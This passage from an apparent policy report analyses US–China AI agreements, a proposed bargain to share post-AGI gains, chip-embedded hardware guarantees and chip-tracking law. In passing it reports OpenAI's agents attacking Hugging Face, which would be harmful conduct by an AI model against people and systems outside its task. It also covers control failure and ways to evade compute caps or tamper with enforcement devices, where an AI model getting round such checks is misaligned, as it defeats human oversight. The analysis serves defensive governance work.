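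An unwritten promise gives the other side very little to check. Either government could later say the agreement meant something else, and it would be hard to prove that a commander had followed a machine's advice without thinking. Even if both governments keep the promise, it does not limit how capable a model either country trains.

Koonin could reasonably count these contacts as another case of states agreeing to something that requires no sacrifice from them. But Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and secure lines between officials, and the talks have produced part of that. Their next steps would give better evidence, with each country confidentially disclosing its most dangerous systems to the other every year and giving warning before very large training runs. Neither government has publicly agreed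 to do this, and a later bargain might also have to settle how they would share the gains.

### After a crisis

In the Chatham House study *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding rules may become possible only after AI has caused a disaster, though they don't want one. They argue that a crisis can make officials act quickly and can weaken the people who normally block agreements, but only for a short time.

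Some crises produce lasting rules and others don't:

- The financial crisis of 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board and to stricter capital rules for banks. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it had spread, and central banks already had the power to act.
- The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganized its defenses, but little changed internationally because no international body had the job of responding.
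- The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments blamed one another, argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

An AI disaster might easily resemble the pandemic. If an American model caused it, China could blame American recklessness and keep building. The two governments might also disagree about whether the model had acted on its own or someone had misused it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm fell mostly on one company and nobody died. The attack prompted bills and speeches, but it was too small and one-sided to force an agreement between rivals.

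If a crisis does make a treaty possible, the outcome will depend on what has been prepared. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, in separate parts that negotiators can combine to suit the event. They also want governments to agree on red lines, set up private channels between officials, and give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. Companies would have to build ways to shut models down quickly and share information with governments.

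The early Cold War supports the case for drafting a treaty before countries are ready to sign it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty covering only tests that outsiders could detect. The Cuban missile crisis came two months later. By August 1963 the three countries had signed such a treaty, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Starting with what can be detected would be a sensible precedent for AI. Governments could begin with the largest data centers, which are easy to find, and leave the research ban until they knew how to enforce it.

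The objection to this strategy is that the first real crisis might leave no chance to act afterwards. Scher and colleagues believe people would get only one chance to learn whether their methods can control a system able to take over. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), legal scholar Simon Chesterman and computer scientist Wendy Hall also reject waiting and call for governments to start building a global AI agency now. Much of the work would be the same either way, since an agency needs inspectors, legal definitions and agreed ways to share secrets.

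A treaty kept in reserve for an emergency would also need regular updating. If training keeps getting three times as efficient each year, by late 2028 a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ three years earlier. Governments could lower the limit quickly, but finding the chips would take much longer, and the draft allows only 120 days for it. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking chips before anyone agrees to a halt.

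## A US–China bargain made before either side knows who will win

Scher and colleagues' treaty would stop the United States and China from building superintelligence. The two countries could instead keep building and agree in advance how to share the gains. If each could count on half the gains no matter which built it first, neither would have much reason to rush, so a sharing deal might also slow development.

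Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for such a deal in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). It thinks the United States and China would have to agree early, because the deal depends on neither knowing who would otherwise win.

### Why rivals might accept fair terms

Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty explains why rivals might agree at all. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* lists several conditions that must hold before selfish people would back a rule slanted toward their own side. They must be able to predict which issues will come up and how a neutral rule would decide them. They must know of a slanted rule that would do better for them on those issues, and expect its benefits to outweigh any harm it does them on others. They must also get everyone else to accept it.

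People choosing rules for a long future usually can't tell which rules will favor them, so they choose rules that work well for the average member of the group. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who agree on the rules of a game before playing. No player knows which rule will help them in a particular round, so the players can discuss the rules without much conflict.

The more general and long-lasting a rule is, the harder it is for people to predict how it will affect them. A wheat farmer knows what losing next year's subsidy would cost, but would find it much harder to predict the effect of a thirty-year ban on all subsidies, because the ban would also end the taxes that pay for everyone else's.

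The philosopher John Rawls made a similar idea famous as the "veil of ignorance," in which people imagine that they don't know who they are. In Buchanan and Tullock's version, the uncertainty is real. American and Chinese negotiators know which country they represent but not which one will be ahead in ten years, and the veil lasts only as long as they remain uncertain about that.

### The gamble and the even split

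Forethought's example concerns a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a country's ability to get the outcomes it wants by every kind of power, and to stay in that position indefinitely.

Suppose the United States and China agree that each has a 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each. The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, so a country that cared only about averages would see almost no difference.

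Forethought assumes that countries care about orders of magnitude instead. It scores each outcome by its base-10 logarithm, so 1 unit scores 0, 100 units score 2 and 10,000 units score 4. Going from 1 unit to 10 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If p is a country's chance of winning, its gamble scores

p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p

and is worth the same to it as a certain 10^(4p) units. When p is one half, that is 10², or 100 units. The even split offers fifty times as much.

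| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The United States prefers an even split as long as 4p is below 3.70, the score of 5,000 units, which means its chance of winning, p, is below 92.5%. The same limit applies to China, so both sides prefer an even split only when the odds are between about 8% and 92%. If the United States has a 95% chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units to it, and it will accept only a share at least that large. A deal is still possible because China would accept almost any share rather than take a 5% chance of winning, but the terms would favor the United States.

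The leftover amount tends to shrink as the future becomes clearer. Suppose the American chance of winning is 80% today and will be either 70% or 90% next year, with equal probability. The leftover amount is 8,409 units today and would be either 9,353 or 6,016 next year, an average of 7,685.

The leader may still want to wait. If the two countries always divide the leftover amount evenly, the United States gets about 5,790 units today. Next year it would get either 5,310 or 6,990, and it values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 6,090. China would get 4,210 today and values its own gamble at only 3,760. Together, the two countries value waiting at 9,850, which is 150 less than the 10,000 units they can divide today. China could therefore offer the United States 6,150 units now and keep 3,850, and both would do better than by waiting. Forethought concludes that both should want the earliest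 possible deal, whatever the odds.

### What the result depends on

This argument assumes that countries are risk-averse, meaning that they will accept a lower average payoff in exchange for certainty. If neither is, no bargain is possible, because each would want 5,000.5 units to give up an even gamble and only 10,000 are available in total. If only China is risk-averse, a deal is still possible, but the United States would want slightly more than half even at equal odds. Real leaders may be less risk-averse than a logarithmic utility function implies. A leader who believes that one system of government should prevail everywhere might see half of the future as not much better than none.

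The size of the loss matters too. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, an even gamble would be worth 3,000 units instead of 100. The even split would then suit both countries only if each country's chance of winning were between 27% and 73%.

The loser might well keep that much. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because the winner would have to reduce the damage from the loser's retaliation to a level it could accept. Against a country with nuclear weapons, that would take several difficult technical achievements at once. If neither country can win outright, each has less to insure against. Forethought's example also leaves out the possibility that both countries lose control of their AI. In that case a promise of half the resources would be worthless, so a sharing deal can't replace rules about how fast or how safely to build.

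The two countries must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. If each thinks its chance is 90%, a deal is still possible because each needs only 3,981 units. But a country can demand nearly two-thirds of the units if it convinces its rival that its own chance of winning is 95%, so both have a reason to exaggerate their chances.

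Estimates of the current gap vary a good deal:

- Epoch AI, a research group, finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of between 4 and 14 months.
- American government testers put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.
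- In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese models just 3 percent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.
- In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months. It cited American limits on renting chips and stronger defenses against distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.

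Nobody knows how to turn a lead of several months in AI into a probability of dominating the world. One careful analyst could put the American chance at 60% and another at 95%, and only the first would advise the president to accept an equal split with China.

American officials don't talk as though they were unsure who will win. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead and that China was "probably many years behind" on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In Forethought's example, Buchanan and Tullock's exception for groups that already hold power applies once the leader's chance of winning passes 92.5%.

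### When the veil lifts

Suppose the two countries sign an even split and one then pulls far ahead. The leader gets 5,000 units if it keeps the deal. Breaking the deal gets it 10,000 if it succeeds and perhaps 1 if it fails. This is the same choice as before, so the leader does better by breaking the deal once it is more than 92.5% sure of success. The deal therefore becomes less secure as it becomes clearer who will win, which is when the losing side needs it.

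The test q × P + R ≥ G seems unlikely to be met here, because a country that has won for good faces no penalty for breaking the bargain and has little use for a reputation. James I had more reason to protect his reputation, since he had to borrow again.

Forethought's first answer is balanced growth, in which the two countries would expand in step and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or grabbed extra resources. This would work only if each can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the future, and if no single act of cheating can be decisive.

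The last condition matters most, as some invented numbers show. Score a year under the deal at 3.7, a year of successful cheating at 4, and each later year of open rivalry at 2. Let d be how much a country values next year compared with this one. Keeping the deal is better if

3.7 ≥ 4 − 2d

so d needs to be only 0.15, and nearly every government is that patient. But if one act of cheating wins permanently, the cheater scores 4 every year, and no amount of patience keeps it honest.

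Whether cheating can be decisive depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that each side would stay vulnerable to retaliation. Forethought suggests that each country might similarly leave the others a way to disable its AI. This could fail if a country built the decisive technology in secret, and the US and China have made little progress on monitoring. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how even the Shenzhen understanding would work. Balanced growth would also reverse American policy, since Washington tightened its chip controls in November to hold China back.

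A stranger proposal is to let AI systems enforce the deal, even against the government that built them. They could retaliate automatically, as the Soviet "Dead Hand" system was supposed to do after a nuclear attack, but in proportion to the breach. They could also damage their own country's assets if it cheated. This addresses time inconsistency because the government could no longer act on a later temptation to cheat.

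The rival would still have to confirm that the system does what its builders promise, which may be as hard as finding a secret weapons program. Patell and Guest add that nobody can yet make AI systems refuse certain requests reliably. The enforcer would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same commitment. They warn that a method for keeping an AI system's goals the same across generations could also lock in bad goals and stop people from correcting mistakes.

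The two countries could instead build a joint, AI-run military force strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have dominated everyone else, but Forethought hopes a jointly designed AI would be harder to capture. Readers who replied to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, had more drastic ideas. One suggested that the countries build a single superintelligence together, which would also enforce the bargain. Another preferred that they agree not to build one until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe.

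A deal that expires requires less trust. A first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. But an expiring deal gives both countries a reason to race for a strong position at the renewal. If the United States had a 95 percent chance of winning by then, it would demand at least a 63 percent share in the second deal. Both countries would expect this from the start, so the first deal might collapse early.

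### How a leader might bind itself

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly make a smaller promise. Under a policy they call restraint, it would promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could do so easily. It would do this out of self-interest, because the promise would give rivals less reason to start a preventive war.

In Forethought's units, restraint might mean leaving the loser 1,000 units instead of 1. If both countries promised this, an even gamble would be worth 3,000 units to each instead of 100. On the logarithmic scale, that is 87 percent of the improvement an even split would bring. The promise would also be easier to keep than an even split because the winner would give up only a tenth of its gains. Breaking it would be worthwhile only if the winner were nearly 99 percent sure of getting away with it.

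Rivals would still have to believe the promise. A penalty that seems enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The officials who make the promise may also be replaced, or changed by power, before they have to keep it.

Patell and Guest model a leading state that is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival that can't tell which. An aggressive state will imitate a restrained one until it is strong enough to strike. Spending money therefore doesn't prove good faith, because an aggressive state would willingly spend it too. In their basic model, a promise reassures the rival only if an aggressive state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a loss, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

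They consider several ways to raise the cost:

- Chips in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack.
- Automatic penalties. American assets, such as military data centers, would lock or shut down if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

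Each has an obvious gap. A country strong enough to overrun its rivals might also take its chips back, though it would have to hit two targets at once. Either side might fool the sensors, and a false alarm could be disastrous. The United States could build new weapons without the restrictions, although rules built into the chips might make that harder.

More ordinary measures are weaker, but officials could start on them now. They could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, appoint people with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over the use of force. The last of these would need careful drafting, because a 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over in an hour.

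Such measures may be enough while rivals are still uncertain who will win. Suppose that being overrun would be ten times as bad for China as fighting a preventive war now. China would then attack only if it put the chance of being overrun above 10 percent. It might think there is a 40 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it to overrun China. These multiply to 12 percent, so China would attack. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 40 percent, the total would fall to 9.6 percent and China would hold back. If China were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, restraint would have to reduce the last figure to 10 percent or less, which would be much harder.

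### Deciding too soon

The most serious objection is that governments would be dividing something they don't yet understand. Forethought distinguishes a bet that turns out badly from one that was foolish at the time. A homeowner whose house never burns down was not wrong to buy insurance. But in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, sold theirs for very little. A small group of insiders gained much of the wealth.

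Governments would have better advice than those Russians, but they would be deciding for people who had no say. Forethought says its deals would improve both parties' prospects and hurt nobody else. That is doubtful when two countries divide most of the future between them, because more than three-quarters of humanity lives elsewhere. In Buchanan and Tullock's argument, a rule protects only the people whose consent it requires. Forethought could fairly answer that other countries would be worse off under a single dominant power, since two powers at least give people somewhere else to go.

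Its safeguards are mostly designed for private deals, such as two people insuring each other's future wealth. Only people who showed they understood a deal could sign it. Nobody could stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim. A court, or an AI model the parties had chosen in advance, could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people knew at the time.

Letting either superpower cancel the deal would be dangerous, because the country that pulled ahead would be the first to want to cancel. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes letting a better, later arrangement replace an early deal. That is safer than a right to cancel if both countries must agree to the replacement, though the stronger one might pressure the other into agreeing.

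A cap would do less damage. If the two countries pooled a fifth of the future resources and split that fifth evenly, the winner would end up with 9,000 units and the loser with 1,000. The difference between their scores would fall from 4 to a little under 1, so most of the reason to race would disappear. That holds only on the logarithmic scale, because a government that valued every unit equally would still have 8,000 units to gain by winning.

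## Rules built into AI chips

An agreement between the United States and China is weakest when one of them pulls ahead and could win by breaking it. One proposed remedy is to build the agreement's rules into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security device attached to the AI chips in data centers. The device could prove to outsiders how an owner had used a chip, and it could block uses that break a rule. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work, which builds on an idea from co-author David Dalrymple.

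### A processor in a sealed case

The device has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer placed between the AI chip and the rest of the data center, where it can inspect the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. The secure enclosure is a case around the chip and the processor. Depending on the design, it either shows that somebody has opened it or disables the chip when somebody tries.

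The simplest useful rule is a cap on the size of a training run. It is hard to enforce because a large run uses thousands of chips, none of which performs more than a small part of the work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose counting like this:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory and a counter at zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs.
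3. When the chip sends results to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed and how many operations each performed.
4. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, keeping the highest figure for each chip.
5. If the total would exceed the cap, the processor stops the work.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. The correct total is 3,000. With a single running total, A's processor would add the 3,000 received from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

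A developer could try to evade the cap by stopping just below it and feeding the half-trained model back in as if it were fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having auditors vouch for outside data or requiring a delay before the chips can use it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, with a total of 27 months of waiting between runs.

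The device could also require a safety test at regular intervals during training, prevent a finished model from being moved to chips without the device, or stop a chip from working outside an approved region. It could also require a license that expires. Petrie and colleagues point out that an expiring license is the only reliable off switch, because an owner can block a "stop" signal but can't forge a renewal.

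Governments could also use the device only for verification. It would sign statements such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations" without revealing anything else about the model, and people would handle any punishment.

A chip can't detect what its owner intends, because a model looking for flaws in software does much the same calculations whether its user plans to fix them or exploit them. Nor can a chip check that a model is "safe" until researchers define the word precisely enough to compute it.

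### Promises the owner can't revoke

Petrie and colleagues also describe an option between voluntary proof and imposed rules, which they call a binding commitment. An owner chooses a rule and locks its chips into it for a fixed period. The owner can't undo the lock early, and the device can prove to rivals that the lock is in place.

This addresses time inconsistency directly, because the owner can't gain from breaking its promise during the term unless it defeats the device. The temptation returns when the commitment expires.

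Early renewal addresses this problem. Each party promises to renew its commitment some time before the old one expires, so that the others learn of a missed renewal while the lock still holds. Suppose the United States and China each lock their chips into a training cap until December 31 and promise to renew by October 1. If China has not renewed by then, the United States has three months to reopen talks or plan its own next training run before any Chinese chip is released from the cap.

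Renewing first is risky. If the United States renews all its chips for another year and China then declines, American chips stay locked while Chinese chips are unlocked. A conditional promise ("we renew if you do") would solve this, but it is hard to program into a chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the countries take turns renewing a portion of their chips. If each has a million chips and renews 100,000 at a time, the one that goes first never has more than 100,000 extra chips locked.

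A company could use the same tool. Anthropic could have used a cap on large runs to lock in its postponement of pre-training until January, so that others would not have to trust it to wait. But Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so the cloud companies that own the chips would have had to agree.

### The first defector's gain

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple model to ask when such an agreement would last. Two blocs have agreed to limit AI, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one defects, the other soon finds out and both race. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability d. The bloc that defected first wins with probability p. Neither bloc gains by defecting if

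W × (1 − d) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie think W might be 1.5 and d at least 10 percent. The agreement then holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If d is above one third, it holds even if the defector is sure to win, provided no catastrophe happens. (They print the general form of this second threshold as 1/W, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W.)

An agreement can't do much about how highly governments value victory, but its design affects p. Other things being equal, the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest gain in its chance of winning.

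Rules that the chips enforce may be less stable than rules that governments only check, even though they look safer. When a verification agreement breaks down, the honest bloc can start racing the same day. But when chips enforce the rules, a bloc that has secretly found a way around the device races alone until its rival can unlock its own chips.

As an illustration, suppose the first defector wins 55 percent of the time under a verification agreement and 85 percent of the time under enforced rules, and that W is 1.5. The table shows what defecting is worth, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.

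| | Defector's chance of winning | Value of defecting if d = 10% | Value of defecting if d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | 55% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Enforced rules, with a secret way around them | 85% | 1.15 | 0.89 |

At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, only the verification agreement holds. At 30 percent, both do.

The comparison understates one advantage of enforced rules. A bloc can leave a verification agreement on any day, but to get around an enforcement device, it must first find a flaw. Enforced rules are also better if a bloc could gain a decisive advantage from a few hours of cheating, because the honest bloc would have no time to respond. Aarne and Petrie did not think such a quick win plausible in 2025.

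The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also matters, since most governments would presumably prefer losing to extinction. If losing is worth 0.5, the agreement holds only while the first defector's chance of winning is below 61 percent, instead of 74. The leading country may also never sign. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning without an agreement would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the other side offered it better terms.

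The model also suggests a tradeoff in how long binding commitments should last. A five-year lock is more reassuring than a three-month one, but if the other side finds a flaw, the honest bloc could be unable to respond for up to five years. With three-month locks, it could respond within three months. Shorter terms therefore limit what a cheater can gain, but they require more frequent renewals, each of which could fail.

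### Who holds the keys

Under this proposal, each chip leaves the factory with initial rules and a list of the parties who may change them. The list works at the constitutional level because it determines who can make every later rule. A chip accepts an update only if enough of the listed parties have signed it with their secret keys.

Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a small group of major states, all of which must sign any new rule. Each rule would last perhaps three months, after which the chips would lock until their owners installed a current one. The expiry date forces everyone to update, but it also makes a veto more powerful. A country that refuses to sign an ordinary amendment leaves the old rule in force, whereas a refusal here would let the old rule expire and shut down every chip with the device. One country could threaten a shutdown to win concessions from the others, and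 a country that had secretly freed its own chips would have a strong incentive to do so, because its chips would keep running.

To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules. If a single signature were enough, a government could sign a strict new rule in public and secretly extend the old one for a hidden data center. In a group of three, however, two members would form a majority and could still threaten the third.

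A supermajority could replace the unanimous vote, but the majority might then pass a rule that targets an outvoted country's chips. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept that risk if they were unsure which of them would be targeted, an instance of Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty. But a country that expects to be outvoted would insist on a veto.

Dalrymple originally proposed that the chips reject certain future rules, such as one ordering them to report on their users. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions, because someone would have to define a forbidden rule precisely enough for a processor to recognize it, in code that nobody could correct later. They also doubted that the people writing the rules would choose to limit their own power. A permanent minimum that always allowed small groups of chips to run anything could give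 some protection, but any bug in it would also be permanent.

### Chips without the device

The chips that companies already own do not have the device. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to build it into their leading designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. If work began in December 2026, the older chips would drop out sometime between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Until then, governments would need a register of these chips and inspections to make sure nobody was collecting them. Replacing the network cards in existing servers would be faster, but an attacker could detach such an add-on more easily than a built-in device.

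A country that can make its own chips can leave gradually by producing them without the device. Aarne and Petrie note that no country yet has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so this would take time and others would probably notice. But American policy is pushing China to make its own chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a device fitted to its new chips would mostly bind developers in the United States and allied countries.

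Physical tampering is the other main weakness. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures sold today, though at an unknown cost per chip. Verification needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, since inspectors can act on what they find. Binding commitments, the most interesting use of the device, need much stronger protection, because a country that has decided to break its promise won't care about leaving evidence. The enclosure must ruin the chip before anyone can remove the rule.

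Petrie and Aarne estimate that a first working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $100 million of revenue in about 13 hours, so money is not the main obstacle.

### Chip tracking in Congress

By December 2026, Congress was close to requiring a much simpler feature. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from reaching China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

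The bill does not specify a tracking method. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains a popular one, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and the chip sends back proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

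On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The package also includes two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense package every year for more than half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them.

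In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip bill from the defense package. An industry group that included Nvidia also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia lost support in Washington in November 2026 during a scandal that led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign briefly. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

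The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large data center holds. Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who refuse it (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software only reads data and sends it to a service Nvidia runs, though on the two newest generations of chips it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. At launch, Nvidia stressed that the software contained no "kill switch" (Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025).

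Fleet Intelligence can therefore help show where a chip is, but it can't limit what the chip computes or make an owner keep a promise. Petrie and colleagues expected export controls to create demand for features like these, which governments could later adapt for international agreements. But China would have good reason to distrust a device that began as an American tool for denying it chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only when the two agreed. That would roughly double the cost of the security, perhaps from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

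The Chip Security Act would also require Commerce to study further safeguards, which could lead to a legal requirement for a device that enforces rules about training. But the bill covers only chips sent abroad, so chips in American data centers, where most frontier models are trained, would not need even a location check.
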